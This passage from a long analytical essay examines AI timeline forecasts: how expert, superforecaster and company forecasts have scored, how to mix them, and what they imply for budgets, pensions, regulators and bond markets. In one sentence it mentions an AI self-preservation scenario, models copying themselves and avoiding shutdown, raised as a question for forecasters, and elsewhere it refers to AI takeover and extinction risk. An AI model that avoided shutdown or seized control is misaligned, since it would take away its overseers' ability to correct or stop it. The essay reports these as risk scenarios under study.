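He gives two explanations for his misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he had forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also misread how benchmark scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one in a few steps. He studies AI forecasts for a living, yet he made the same error that Wagenaar found in people who extended a growing series by intuition.

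Other groups made similar errors. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new model reached that score soon after the survey closed. The miss was smaller than it sounds, because 33% meant solving five of fifteen problems. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, and its median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

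Todd chose which forecasts to include, and most of them concern benchmark performance and revenue, which are easy to measure and have grown unusually fast. He also took a side in the debate he is scoring, although he reports his own misses more prominently than anyone else's.

Company leaders look less accurate when only their boldest forecasts are counted. The unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and graded four as misses. Three came from heads of AI companies: Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The website collects the boldest predictions, so its 20% success rate can't be compared with Todd's broader judgement. But anyone who planned around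 Musk's date would have been badly misled, and adding up to a year to company leaders' forecasts doesn't make one like his reliable.

### What cautious forecasters got right

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output or employment by now, and they were right. Todd also wrote that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while." Because both sides predicted this, the small effect so far is poor evidence against people who expect rapid change later, though it does count against anyone who expected mass unemployment by 2026.

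People who expected fast AI progress overestimated public concern about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts of the year's benchmark scores were mostly close. On FrontierMath, for instance, they forecast 40% and the result was 40.7%. But they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. They also forecast that three leading AI companies would have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

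This group's accuracy on benchmarks suggests that people who follow AI closely can forecast its progress a year ahead without large errors. Even they found it harder to forecast what happens outside the laboratory, overestimating some outcomes and underestimating others. That fits what Wise found in much older forecasts.

LEAP's experts are also cautious about AI's economic effects. In its most recent survey wave, the institute asked them to assume rapid progress, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently, and gives a one-in-ten chance that growth is 10% or more. Davidson's threshold for explosive growth was 30%. Much of the panel's disagreement with the believers is therefore about how very capable AI would affect the economy.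 Nobody has a scored record of forecasting that, because it hasn't happened yet.

### Do accurate forecasters expect an early date?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk that AI causes human extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, so a reader can't use short-run accuracy to choose between high and low estimates of these risks.

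This result is weaker than it may appear because the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which left little difference in skill to correlate with anything. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change.

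The 2025 survey came closer to testing people's views on timelines. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI explains how someone can forecast benchmarks well and still expect human-level machines to arrive late. Ege Erdil, who expects the full automation of remote work to take decades, and Eli Lifland disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how much a high score proves.

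So a reader can't settle the argument about 2040 by asking who was right about 2025. But the speed of AI progress did surprise the panel's members, as it did nearly everyone else, and their ratings of its impact then rose. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who gave ratings in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average went up by 0.20 points on Silver's scale and the superforecasters' by 0.39. A reader in December 2026 has seen results that the panel had not, and can reasonably assume that its next AGI date will be somewhat earlier than 2050. The reader shouldn't assume a large shift, though, because people who already expected a breakthrough should not change their forecasts much when it happens.

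### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether forecasters disagree only because they have not heard each other's arguments properly. It brought together 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports the results.

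The groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

| | Before | After | Equivalent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |

A sceptic who started at 0.10% would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250 to reach the worried group's final 20%, but the arguments supplied a ratio of only 1.2. The small change in the worried group was only partly due to the arguments. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

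The participants also looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. AI's near-term economic effects, which come up constantly in public arguments, mattered little to either side.

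The groups agreed about more than one would expect from their headline numbers. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work. They disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

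The disagreement came from different priors. Many sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted to see demonstrations. More arguments of the same kind were therefore unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

The experiment was small, and its organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so it doesn't show how an undecided person would respond. It also took place before most of the AI progress of the past three years. But it makes it unlikely that the sceptics' numbers were low simply because they didn't know or understand the arguments. Skilled forecasters studied the arguments for two weeks' worth of working hours, understood them, and were not persuaded. A reader who finds the same arguments compelling after an afternoon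 has reason to ask what those forecasters noticed that the reader didn't, or what they missed.

### The case for deferring

The best general argument for following the majority is that combined forecasts tend to beat individual ones, because people's separate errors partly cancel out. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical participant by about one standard deviation. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a study of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. In that study, the groups' probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias.

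Averaging forecasts cancels errors only if people make different ones. On AI mathematics, researchers, superforecasters, panel experts and Todd all missed in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would not have produced a good one. Deference makes this problem worse. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the questions that would most change both groups' minds was whether their own peers would change theirs. If everyone waits for everyone else, a consensus can last for some time after most of its members have privately seen reasons to doubt it. Some forecasters therefore publish the estimate they would give before adjusting for other people's opinions.

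AI researchers know part of the subject very well, but building a technology is a different skill from forecasting it. Karnofsky compares relying on them to predict when transformative AI will arrive with relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. If so, the date a majority of all researchers would give is later than the published one.

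Still, a reader who adopted the panel's view would not dismiss rapid change. Someone who shares both of the median expert's answers gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, since 0.8 × 25% is 20%. Anyone who cites expert opinion to support calling the idea absurd has probably not looked up what experts think. The consensus is strong evidence against very early dates, but hardly any evidence against the view that transformative AI could arrive within an ordinary working life.

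### Should anyone wait for a consensus?

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) describes a sceptic who finds the whole subject too wild, doesn't trust their own ability to judge it, and worries that the people discussing it are few, alike and cut off from everyone else. It feels to the sceptic like "a story smart people are telling themselves", with charts added. The sceptic would rather return to the subject once hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised each other's work and reached the kind of agreement that exists on climate change.

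Karnofsky said he had felt this way himself, and accepted everything except the decision to wait. His first reason was that there may not be time. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, people who looked at the best available analyses could see that something big was probably coming, but it didn't fit any pattern that institutions were used to handling. If AI is similar, a consensus will form too late to be useful. This is a good reason to prepare without a consensus, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely to be true.

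His second reason was that a claim nobody takes seriously never gets properly criticised. He and his colleagues had asked AI researchers and economists whether they were wrong, but at first they couldn't state their case precisely enough for anyone to refute it. They then wrote technical reports and paid outside experts to review them. Karnofsky concluded that the case had withstood the reviews, and believed it more strongly than before. But reviews commissioned by an organisation that already believes a claim are a mild test, and the devastating critic he hoped to attract might have seen no reason to reply. The scoring of forecasts since 2022 has been a harder test, because nobody could choose the outcomes.

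Finally, Karnofsky objected that a person who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to notice something important. He accepted some risk of fooling himself in exchange for being right when it matters most. How large that risk is depends on how many wild ideas a person meets. Someone who acts on every unpopular argument they can't refute will waste most of their life on false alarms, as Scott Alexander's experience with alternative ancient history suggests. Karnofsky's answer is to investigate an idea as far as is practical, and then not to dismiss it if the only objection left is the lack of a consensus.

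Part of the sceptic's condition has now been met. Hundreds of experts answer regular surveys about AI, several groups grade the answers, and forecasters criticise each other's models in public. But they still disagree, and after the adversarial collaboration it would be unwise to count on argument alone to change that. Karnofsky can return to the sceptic now if the condition was scrutiny, but if it was unanimity, it may never be met, whether or not the forecasts are right.

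### Mixing the forecasts

The philosopher Toby Ord suggests a middle course between following the majority and picking a favourite, which is to have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. When well-informed people disagree for years, anyone who holds a narrow range of dates must believe that the others are very unlikely to understand the question better. Ord doubts that anyone can justify that belief, since the forecasters come from different fields and know different things.

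In practice, this means averaging whole probability distributions. Ord compared 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of the remote jobs that existed then. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions were wide enough to overlap substantially, and he thinks simply mixing them is a reasonable approach. His own distribution, for AI that could double the pace of scientific progress and, if its aims were wrong, take over the world, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away.

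LEAP's results show how much wider a mixture should be than one expert's view. The variance of a mixture is

**average variance within each forecast + variance between the forecasts**

where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Murphy and colleagues found that experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other each made up about half of the total variation. If the two halves are equal, the mixture has twice the variance of a typical expert's forecast, and its spread in years is √2, or about 1.4, times as large. A reader who borrows a single expert's range, even a sensible expert's, will usually be too sure of the date.

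Mixing forecasts still requires choosing weights. For example, Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 gave TED-AI a 76% chance of arriving by January 2037, while the panel's median view from a few months later gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039. TED-AI requires more ability than AGI and its date is earlier, so mixing the two figures will, if anything, slightly understate the chance of AGI by 2039.

| Weight on Kokotajlo's curve | Weight on the panel | Chance of AGI by 2039 |
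|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 10% | 90% | 26% |
| 25% | 75% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 48% |

The scored record can help set these weights. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% weight on forecasters who expect rapid change, then judges that the surprises since 2022 were three times as probable on their view as on the panel's. The odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, so the weight rises to 25%. The factor of three is only a guess based on the tournament's single-question ratios, and the lack of a link between short-run accuracy and long-run views is a reason not to use a much larger one.

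A mixture of forecasts also limits how badly the reader can do. If one forecaster has a weight of 10%, the mixture's probability for whatever happens is at least a tenth of that forecaster's. Someone who puts all their weight on one side has no such protection if that side is wrong.

Somebody has to decide whose forecasts go into Ord's mixture, and this is a weakness he can't entirely avoid. All three forecasters he included think about AI timelines professionally, which people who consider the subject silly seldom do. Adding a large group who don't expect transformative AI for centuries would push the median much later. His appeal to disagreement among peers is also weaker if some of them have copied each other.

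The choice of weights matters most for the nearest dates. The middle of Lifland and colleagues' range for the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 is 50%. If the panel's median member would say 2%, giving the November forecast a weight of 10% produces a combined estimate of about 7%, and a weight of 25% produces 14%. Most of that comes from one small group, so a reader's estimate for next year depends mainly on how far they trust that group. The choice matters less for arrival by 2039, because even a reader who gives the group no weight would still put the chance at one in five.

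## How does the length of a plan change the weight that rapid change deserves?

Planners can often act without deciding which forecaster is right. They need only estimate the chance that transformative AI arrives before their plan has produced its benefits, which depends on how long the plan takes as much as on the AI timeline.

### From a yearly chance to the chance for a plan

Suppose that in every year that starts without transformative AI, the chance that it arrives is *h*. A plan that takes *H* years avoids it only if it fails to arrive *H* times in a row, which has a probability of (1 − h)^H. The chance that it arrives before the plan has paid off is therefore

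**1 − (1 − h)^H**

If *h*, the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year, is 2%, the chance that it arrives at some point is about 4% over two years, 10% over five, 18% over ten and 45% over thirty. Someone with this view can start each year 98% sure that transformative AI won't arrive that year, and should still give it a nearly even chance of arriving during a thirty-year mortgage.

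By the same formula, someone who ignores risks below 5% can leave AI out of a two-year plan if they believe the yearly chance is below about 2.5%. For a thirty-year plan, they have to believe it is below about 0.17%, or 1 in 600. Both chances feel like "it won't happen this year", so people can't use a sense of implausibility to tell them apart.

A constant yearly chance is a simplification, and uncertainty about *h* lowers the long-run chance of rapid change. Suppose someone thinks *h* is equally likely to be 4% or, because current methods can't produce rapid change, zero. The chance in the first year is still 2%, but the chance over thirty years is 0.5 × (1 − 0.96^30), or 35%, instead of the 45% that a constant 2% gives. It is lower because each year without rapid change makes it more likely that *h* is zero. The chance over two years hardly changes.

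### Three forecasts and four plans

The yearly chance isn't constant in real forecasts either, but a reader can take the same number from them. The table compares a cautious, a middle and an early forecast.

The cautious forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the expert with the median answer on whether AGI will arrive may not have the median answer on when.

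The middle forecast is Toby Ord's, with a 10% chance within three years, 20% within five and 50% by 2038. The early forecast is Kokotajlo's curve for TED-AI, published early in 2026 before he moved his dates earlier. The table uses a constant yearly chance between the published points.

| Plan made at the end of 2026 | Cautious (expert panel) | Middle (Ord) | Early (Kokotajlo, early 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
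| Two-year budget | 3% | 7% | 28% |
| Five-year book | 8% | 20% | 56% |
| Ten-year career change | 16% | 43% | 76% |
| Thirty-year pension or power station | 49% | 64% | About 90% |

The columns cover somewhat different systems. The cautious figures for the next few years are probably too high, because the panel's answers imply a yearly chance of about 1.7% before 2039 and 2.6% in the decade after, so the chance is probably below 1.7% in 2027.

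The probability in the early forecast is about eight times that in the cautious one for a two-year budget, but less than twice as high for a thirty-year plan. Most experts agree with a person who finds rapid change too fantastical to include in next year's budget. If that person also leaves it out of a thirty-year pension plan, they are rejecting the majority view that AGI has close to even odds of arriving within that time.

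Ord splits Kokotajlo's curve by American presidential terms to show why a planner shouldn't pick a single date from it. The curve gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after that. The remaining 24% covered arrival in any later term or not at all. The next term is the most likely, but someone who planned only for that would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

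Planning for a change in 2028 is also very different from planning for one in 2035. In 2028, the president and the leading AI companies will probably be the same as today. Ord points out that by 2035 there may be other leading companies, high unemployment and different attitudes to regulation. He adds that large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote.

### How much of the plan is at risk?

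A plan's exposure to rapid change depends on both the chance that transformative AI arrives before the plan is complete and how much of the plan's value the change would destroy.

Ord, for example, once thought there was no time to write another book about the largest risks to humanity. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then wait at least another year for readers to act on it. But Ord gives transformative AI only a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time. Even if the book would be worthless should transformative AI arrive first, it would keep 80% of its expected value. He now thinks he overestimated the strength of the argument against writing it.

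A project that keeps a share *s* of its value must be at least 1/*s* times as good as an alternative that pays off immediately to be worth choosing. Ord's book must be 1.25 times as good, but on Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve it would keep only 44% of its value and would have to be 2.3 times as good. A ten-year career change must be about 1.2 times as good on the cautious forecast, 1.75 times on the middle one and 4.2 times on the early one.

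These differences are large, but a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI. So even a reader who accepts a forecast that transformative AI will arrive soon can't conclude from the date alone that long projects are pointless.

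The calculation undervalues plans that deliver their benefits gradually. Suppose a power station takes ten years to build and then produces the same amount of electricity every year for twenty years. If transformative AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, it has a 45% chance of arriving within those thirty years. But on average the station will have produced 67% of its electricity before AI arrives, since even if AI arrived in year 25, three-quarters of the electricity would already have been produced.

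What happens to the other third depends on the plan. The station could become more valuable, because AI needs a lot of electricity. A qualification in a profession that AI has mastered could lose most of its value. A pension invested in shares could do extremely well or very badly. So two plans of the same length can be equally likely to encounter transformative AI but stand to gain or lose very different amounts from it.

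### Lead time

Exposure concerns plans that people would make anyway. Preparation for AI itself is different because it has to be finished before AI arrives. The latest safe starting date is the date by which the risk becomes unacceptable, minus the time the preparation takes.

If the government that needs four years to build a competent regulator accepts a 20% chance of being too late, it has to start four years before a forecast reaches 20%. The cautious forecast reaches 20% in 2039, which means starting by 2035. The middle one reaches it at the end of 2031, which means starting by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve passes 20% during 2028, so the government should have started in 2024.

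A long lead time can make even a distant event urgent. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. On the cautious forecast, the chance of AGI reaches 20% in 2039, so anyone who accepted that same risk and wanted ten years to build another such field would have to start by 2029.

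Planners can also calculate the risk of waiting. On the middle forecast, a regulator that takes four years to set up has about a 15% chance of being late if work starts now and 20% if it starts next year. Whether that five-point difference justifies starting now depends on what the regulator costs and what it could prevent.

### What official planners assume

Governments make some of the longest plans, and their official projections allow for only a modest effect from AI. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) projects the British public finances over the next fifty years. In its baseline, output per hour grows by an average of 1.4% a year. Growth starts at 1.0% and rises to 1.5% over ten years, partly because of "a growing effect from AI".

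The OBR cites estimates that AI could add from under 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. But its higher-productivity scenario, which isn't specifically about AI, adds only about 0.4 points, making the economy almost 17% larger than the baseline after fifty years. British output per hour grew by around 2.5% a year from 1975 to 2007, so even this optimistic scenario has slower growth than many of today's pensioners saw while they were working. The lower-productivity scenario leaves the economy about 35% smaller than the baseline.

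Nothing in this range resembles transformative AI. The economy would roughly double in fifty years at the OBR's projected growth of about 1.5% a year, but in under three years at 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

American projections are similar. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects generative AI to raise productivity growth over the next ten years, but still projects slower economic growth in later years than in 2026, partly because an ageing population limits the supply of workers. According to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth in the forecast. Over ten years, that would make the economy about 1% larger.

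These offices have a reasonable defence. The OBR uses its scenarios to show what pressures would build up if policy stayed the same, and says they are not forecasts. Many economists also expect even very capable AI to have a limited effect on growth. The expert panel's median growth forecast for advanced economies in 2050 was 5% a year, even assuming rapid AI progress by 2030.

That figure would still matter a great deal to a fifty-year projection. Suppose growth in 2050 is 5% if AGI has arrived and 1.5% if it hasn't. With a 40% chance of AGI, the average is

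**0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1.5% = 2.9%**

which is nearly twice the OBR's rate. The 5% came from a question about unusually rapid progress, so this is probably too high, but someone who accepts the panel's views can't treat the OBR's baseline as an average of what might happen.

AI could change tax revenue as well as growth. In the OBR's baseline, income tax and National Insurance, which people pay mainly out of their earnings, bring in about 18.5% of national income for the next fifty years, nearly half of government revenue. The OBR discusses separately how AI could reduce the share of income that goes to workers. If that share fell a lot, the economy could boom while the taxes that pay for pensions shrank, unless the government taxed something else.

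Budget analysts can model such possibilities without deciding how likely they are. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, simulates four versions of an AI shock over ten years. It includes effects that ordinary projections leave out, such as people living longer and drawing benefits for more years. In its model, economic growth affects deficits far more than any other factor. CBO's projection that American public debt will reach 175% of national income by 2056 therefore depends heavily on a growth assumption that includes little effect from AI.

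Official projections mostly show what happens if existing trends and laws continue, so a sceptic shouldn't cite them as evidence that governments have examined transformative AI and rejected it. Assuming continuity is usually accurate enough for a two-year budget, but over fifty years it leaves out a possibility that most surveyed experts consider more likely than not.

### What the bond market expects

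Investors who buy thirty-year bonds are also making a long plan, and they lose money if they get it wrong. In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this to argue from real interest rates, which are rates minus inflation, that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon. People have less reason to save today if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. When people save less, there is less money to lend, and borrowers have to pay higher rates.

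Economists summarise the relationship in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

**r = ρ + σg**

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate. *ρ* measures how much people prefer to have things sooner, partly because they might die, and *σ* measures how much they want to spread their consumption evenly over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

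Chow and colleagues then allowed for uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. In their model, AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction when it arrives and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year. They calculated how much different timelines would add to today's thirty-year real interest rate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
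| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The American thirty-year real interest rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in their data had ever passed 5%. They concluded that markets put a very low probability on transformative AI within ten years. Either the markets were right, or people who expected it that soon could make a lot of money by betting that rates would rise.

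Rates have since risen. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, put the thirty-year real rate at around 3% in August 2026, close to its highest in 18 years. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) shows that the ten-year rate was nearly as high in early December.

It's hard to say what this means for AI, even if the model is correct. The thirty-year rate has risen by about 1.4 points since the end of 2022. If AI caused all of that, the table suggests that investors see roughly a one in four chance of transformative AI within twenty years. But the model also gives a rate of 2.8% without AI, so AI would explain almost none of the current level. Chow and colleagues preferred to compare changes, because their model was known to overestimate the level. But changes also have other causes, such as those behind the two-point rise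 during 2022, which they attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

Analysts disagree about why bond yields have risen recently. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports a JPMorgan strategist's view that investors may expect an AI productivity boom. Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, cites a measure by which expectations of stronger growth were the main cause. Robertson emphasises borrowing. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, while governments were also running large deficits. Investors could demand higher rates to absorb all those bonds even if they did not expect AI to be transformative.

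*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) blames government debt for pushing up long-term interest rates. If AI had been pushing them up, they should have fallen when AI shares fell sharply in early November, but they didn't. This is some evidence against an AI explanation, but it covers only one week. Investors were worried about rules for data centres, which might delay transformative AI by a year or two without changing what investors expected over thirty years.

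### Can bonds reveal a timeline at all?

Andrews and Farboodi (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* and found the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. They examined US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Rates fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

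In the simplest model, this would mean that each release made investors expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or a slightly lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. AI might enrich people who save most of their income, which would increase the supply of savings. It might also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They can't tell which explanation is right, but they think the results suggest that investors take transformative AI seriously. If good news about AI can lower rates, low rates don't show that investors expect little from AI.

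The theory also assumes that extra money will be worth much less to people after transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms, some of which may make people want to save more. They may do so if they expect AI to produce new and expensive treatments for ageing, or if they expect to lose their jobs and live on their investments. Chow and colleagues answer that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit nearly everyone, and that interest rates depend most on the wealthy, who would expect to gain. This answer addresses the fear of unemployment better than it addresses the wish to save for things nobody can buy yet.

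The proposed bet on higher interest rates pays off only if many other people change their minds while money is still useful. An investor who expects AI to arrive suddenly, and to make everybody either rich or dead, gains nothing from winning afterwards. Such an investor might spend more now instead, but it would take millions of people doing so to move world interest rates. On this view, rates reflect the expectations of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed investors. The argument is weaker if AI arrives gradually, or if property keeps its value afterwards. Some investors who expected rapid progress have already made a lot of money from AI shares.

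Bond prices show fairly clearly that most investors don't share the earliest forecasts. In the model, a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years adds 6.5 percentage points to the thirty-year rate, and the rate hasn't risen by anything close to that. The ordinary thirty-year rate, which includes expected inflation, did rise in the week when the AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier. Figures in Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) imply a rise of at least 0.18 points between 9 and 13 November. But by 23 November the rate had fallen slightly below its level at the end of October, and such a small, brief rise could have had many causes.

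A reader can count this as one more cautious opinion from people with money at stake. It deserves less weight than Chow and colleagues gave it in 2023, because later evidence has made it unclear whether good news about AI should raise or lower interest rates.

### When the date falls inside the next budget

Until recently, most people could leave transformative AI out of short plans, whatever they thought about 2050. The November forecasts for 2027 make this harder. A British government department's next financial year runs from April 2027 to March 2028, and Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before that year ends. A reader who gives this forecast a weight of only 10% is still left with a 7% chance, which is too high to leave out if they ignore only risks below 5%.

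However, a budget depends on AI's effects, which may come later than the system itself. If those effects take *L* years to reach it, an *H*-year plan is exposed only to systems that arrive in its first *H* − *L* years. With a yearly chance of 2%, a one-year delay lowers the risk to a two-year budget from 4% to 2%, but the risk to a thirty-year plan only from 45% to 44%. A department that runs care homes could reasonably expect a long delay, while one that buys software or defends computer networks might face almost none.

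The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) gives a reason to expect some delay: productivity gains from new technologies usually meet obstacles and take time. But AI can affect a budget before it transforms the economy. Spending on data centres is already putting upward pressure on interest rates, although weak housing investment has offset this so far. A finance department has to plan for next year's borrowing costs even if it thinks TED-AI is decades away.

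Annual budgets are also easier to correct. If TED-AI arrives in late 2027, a department can change its spending plans a few months later. It can't change a twenty-year contract signed in the same budget that quickly, or make up for failing to start building a regulator four years earlier. The right estimate depends on how long a commitment lasts, so some decisions in a one-year budget may deserve a thirty-year estimate.

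## When should a plan act on a forecast that still seems unbelievable?

Homeowners buy fire insurance without believing that their houses will burn down. Similarly, a planner can prepare for transformative AI while expecting it not to arrive in time to matter. Whether to believe a forecast depends only on how probable it is, but whether to prepare also depends on how much there is to lose, how much of that loss preparation would prevent, and how much money and effort it would take.

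### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that rapid change arrives while a measure is in force, *L* the loss it would cause, and *a* the share of that loss the measure would avert. The measure costs *c*, which the planner pays whether or not AI arrives. On average it saves p × a × L, so it is worth taking when

**p × a × L > c, or p > c / (a × L)**

Suppose a measure costs 1 and would avert a fifth of a loss of 100. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is above 1 / (0.2 × 100), or 5%. Someone who puts that probability at 6% should pay for the measure, even though they think there is a 94% chance they will never need it.

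The table shows how much this measure saves on average under each of the cautious, middle and early forecasts described above. The measure is worth its cost wherever the figure is above 1.

| Forecast | Measure in force for two years | Measure in force for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious (expert panel) | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Middle (Ord) | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Early (Kokotajlo, early 2026) | 5.6 | 15.2 |

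The measure is worth adopting in every case except the cautious forecast over two years. Over ten years, even people who disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive should adopt it.

A sceptic who refuses to pay has to be confident that the probability is below 5%, because any weight they give to higher forecasts raises their overall estimate. Someone who gives 80% weight to their own estimate of 1%, and 20% to forecasters who say 25%, has an overall estimate of 5.8% and should pay too.

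Disbelief alone rarely brings a reader's estimate below the threshold. A reader who starts from the panel's 16% over ten years and applies the illustrative likelihood ratio of 0.67 used earlier ends up at 11%. Getting below 5% would require a ratio under 0.28, which means the reader would have to feel disbelief at least three and a half times as often about false forecasts as about true ones. Arb's grades of old predictions showed no difference close to that large.

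### When the threshold is high

The same arithmetic is a reason to avoid drastic steps. Suppose someone is deciding whether to stop saving for a pension. If transformative AI makes savings pointless before they retire, they gain 1 unit by spending the money now. If it doesn't, they lose 9 units by being poor in old age. Stopping makes sense only if *p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 9, where *p* is the probability that AI makes their savings pointless in time, so *p* has to be above 90%.

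Here *p* is the probability that AI arrives in time and makes savings pointless. Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve gives about a 90% chance of arrival within thirty years. If savings then had a 50% chance of being useless, *p* would be 45%, half of what the decision requires. Savings might also become more valuable, since people who can no longer earn a wage have to live on what they own.

Leaving a degree is a similar decision, but it can be hard to undo. A student who leaves now may not get the place back, but could instead stay another year and leave then if the evidence is stronger. When a step is irreversible and waiting does little harm, a probability slightly above the threshold isn't enough to justify the step, because taking it also gives up the chance to decide later with better information.

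### Plans that work either way

Some measures are useful even if AI changes little. If a measure also brings a benefit *b* that doesn't depend on AI, the threshold falls to

**p > (c − b) / (a × L)**

If the measure that costs 1 also brings a benefit of 0.8 whether or not the forecast comes true, it is worth taking when the forecast's probability is above 1%, rather than 5%. If that benefit is at least as large as the cost, the measure is worth taking at any probability, including zero.

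Policy researchers call such measures "no-regrets" actions. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported strong agreement on them among participants in discussions of AGI and global risk, because they don't require a confident forecast. But the label needs checking, because every measure uses money or attention that could go elsewhere, and people who already favour a policy have a motive to call it no-regrets.

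A more careful method is to test a policy against several futures. In *AI Preparedness*, the European think tank CFG picked twenty policy options that it judged would hold up in five scenarios, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to AI systems that automate their own improvement. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* similarly proposes that the United States repair ordinary unemployment insurance instead of designing a special programme for displaced programmers. The system struggled during the Covid-19 pandemic and still leaves gaps, so repairing it would help in the next recession whatever the cause.

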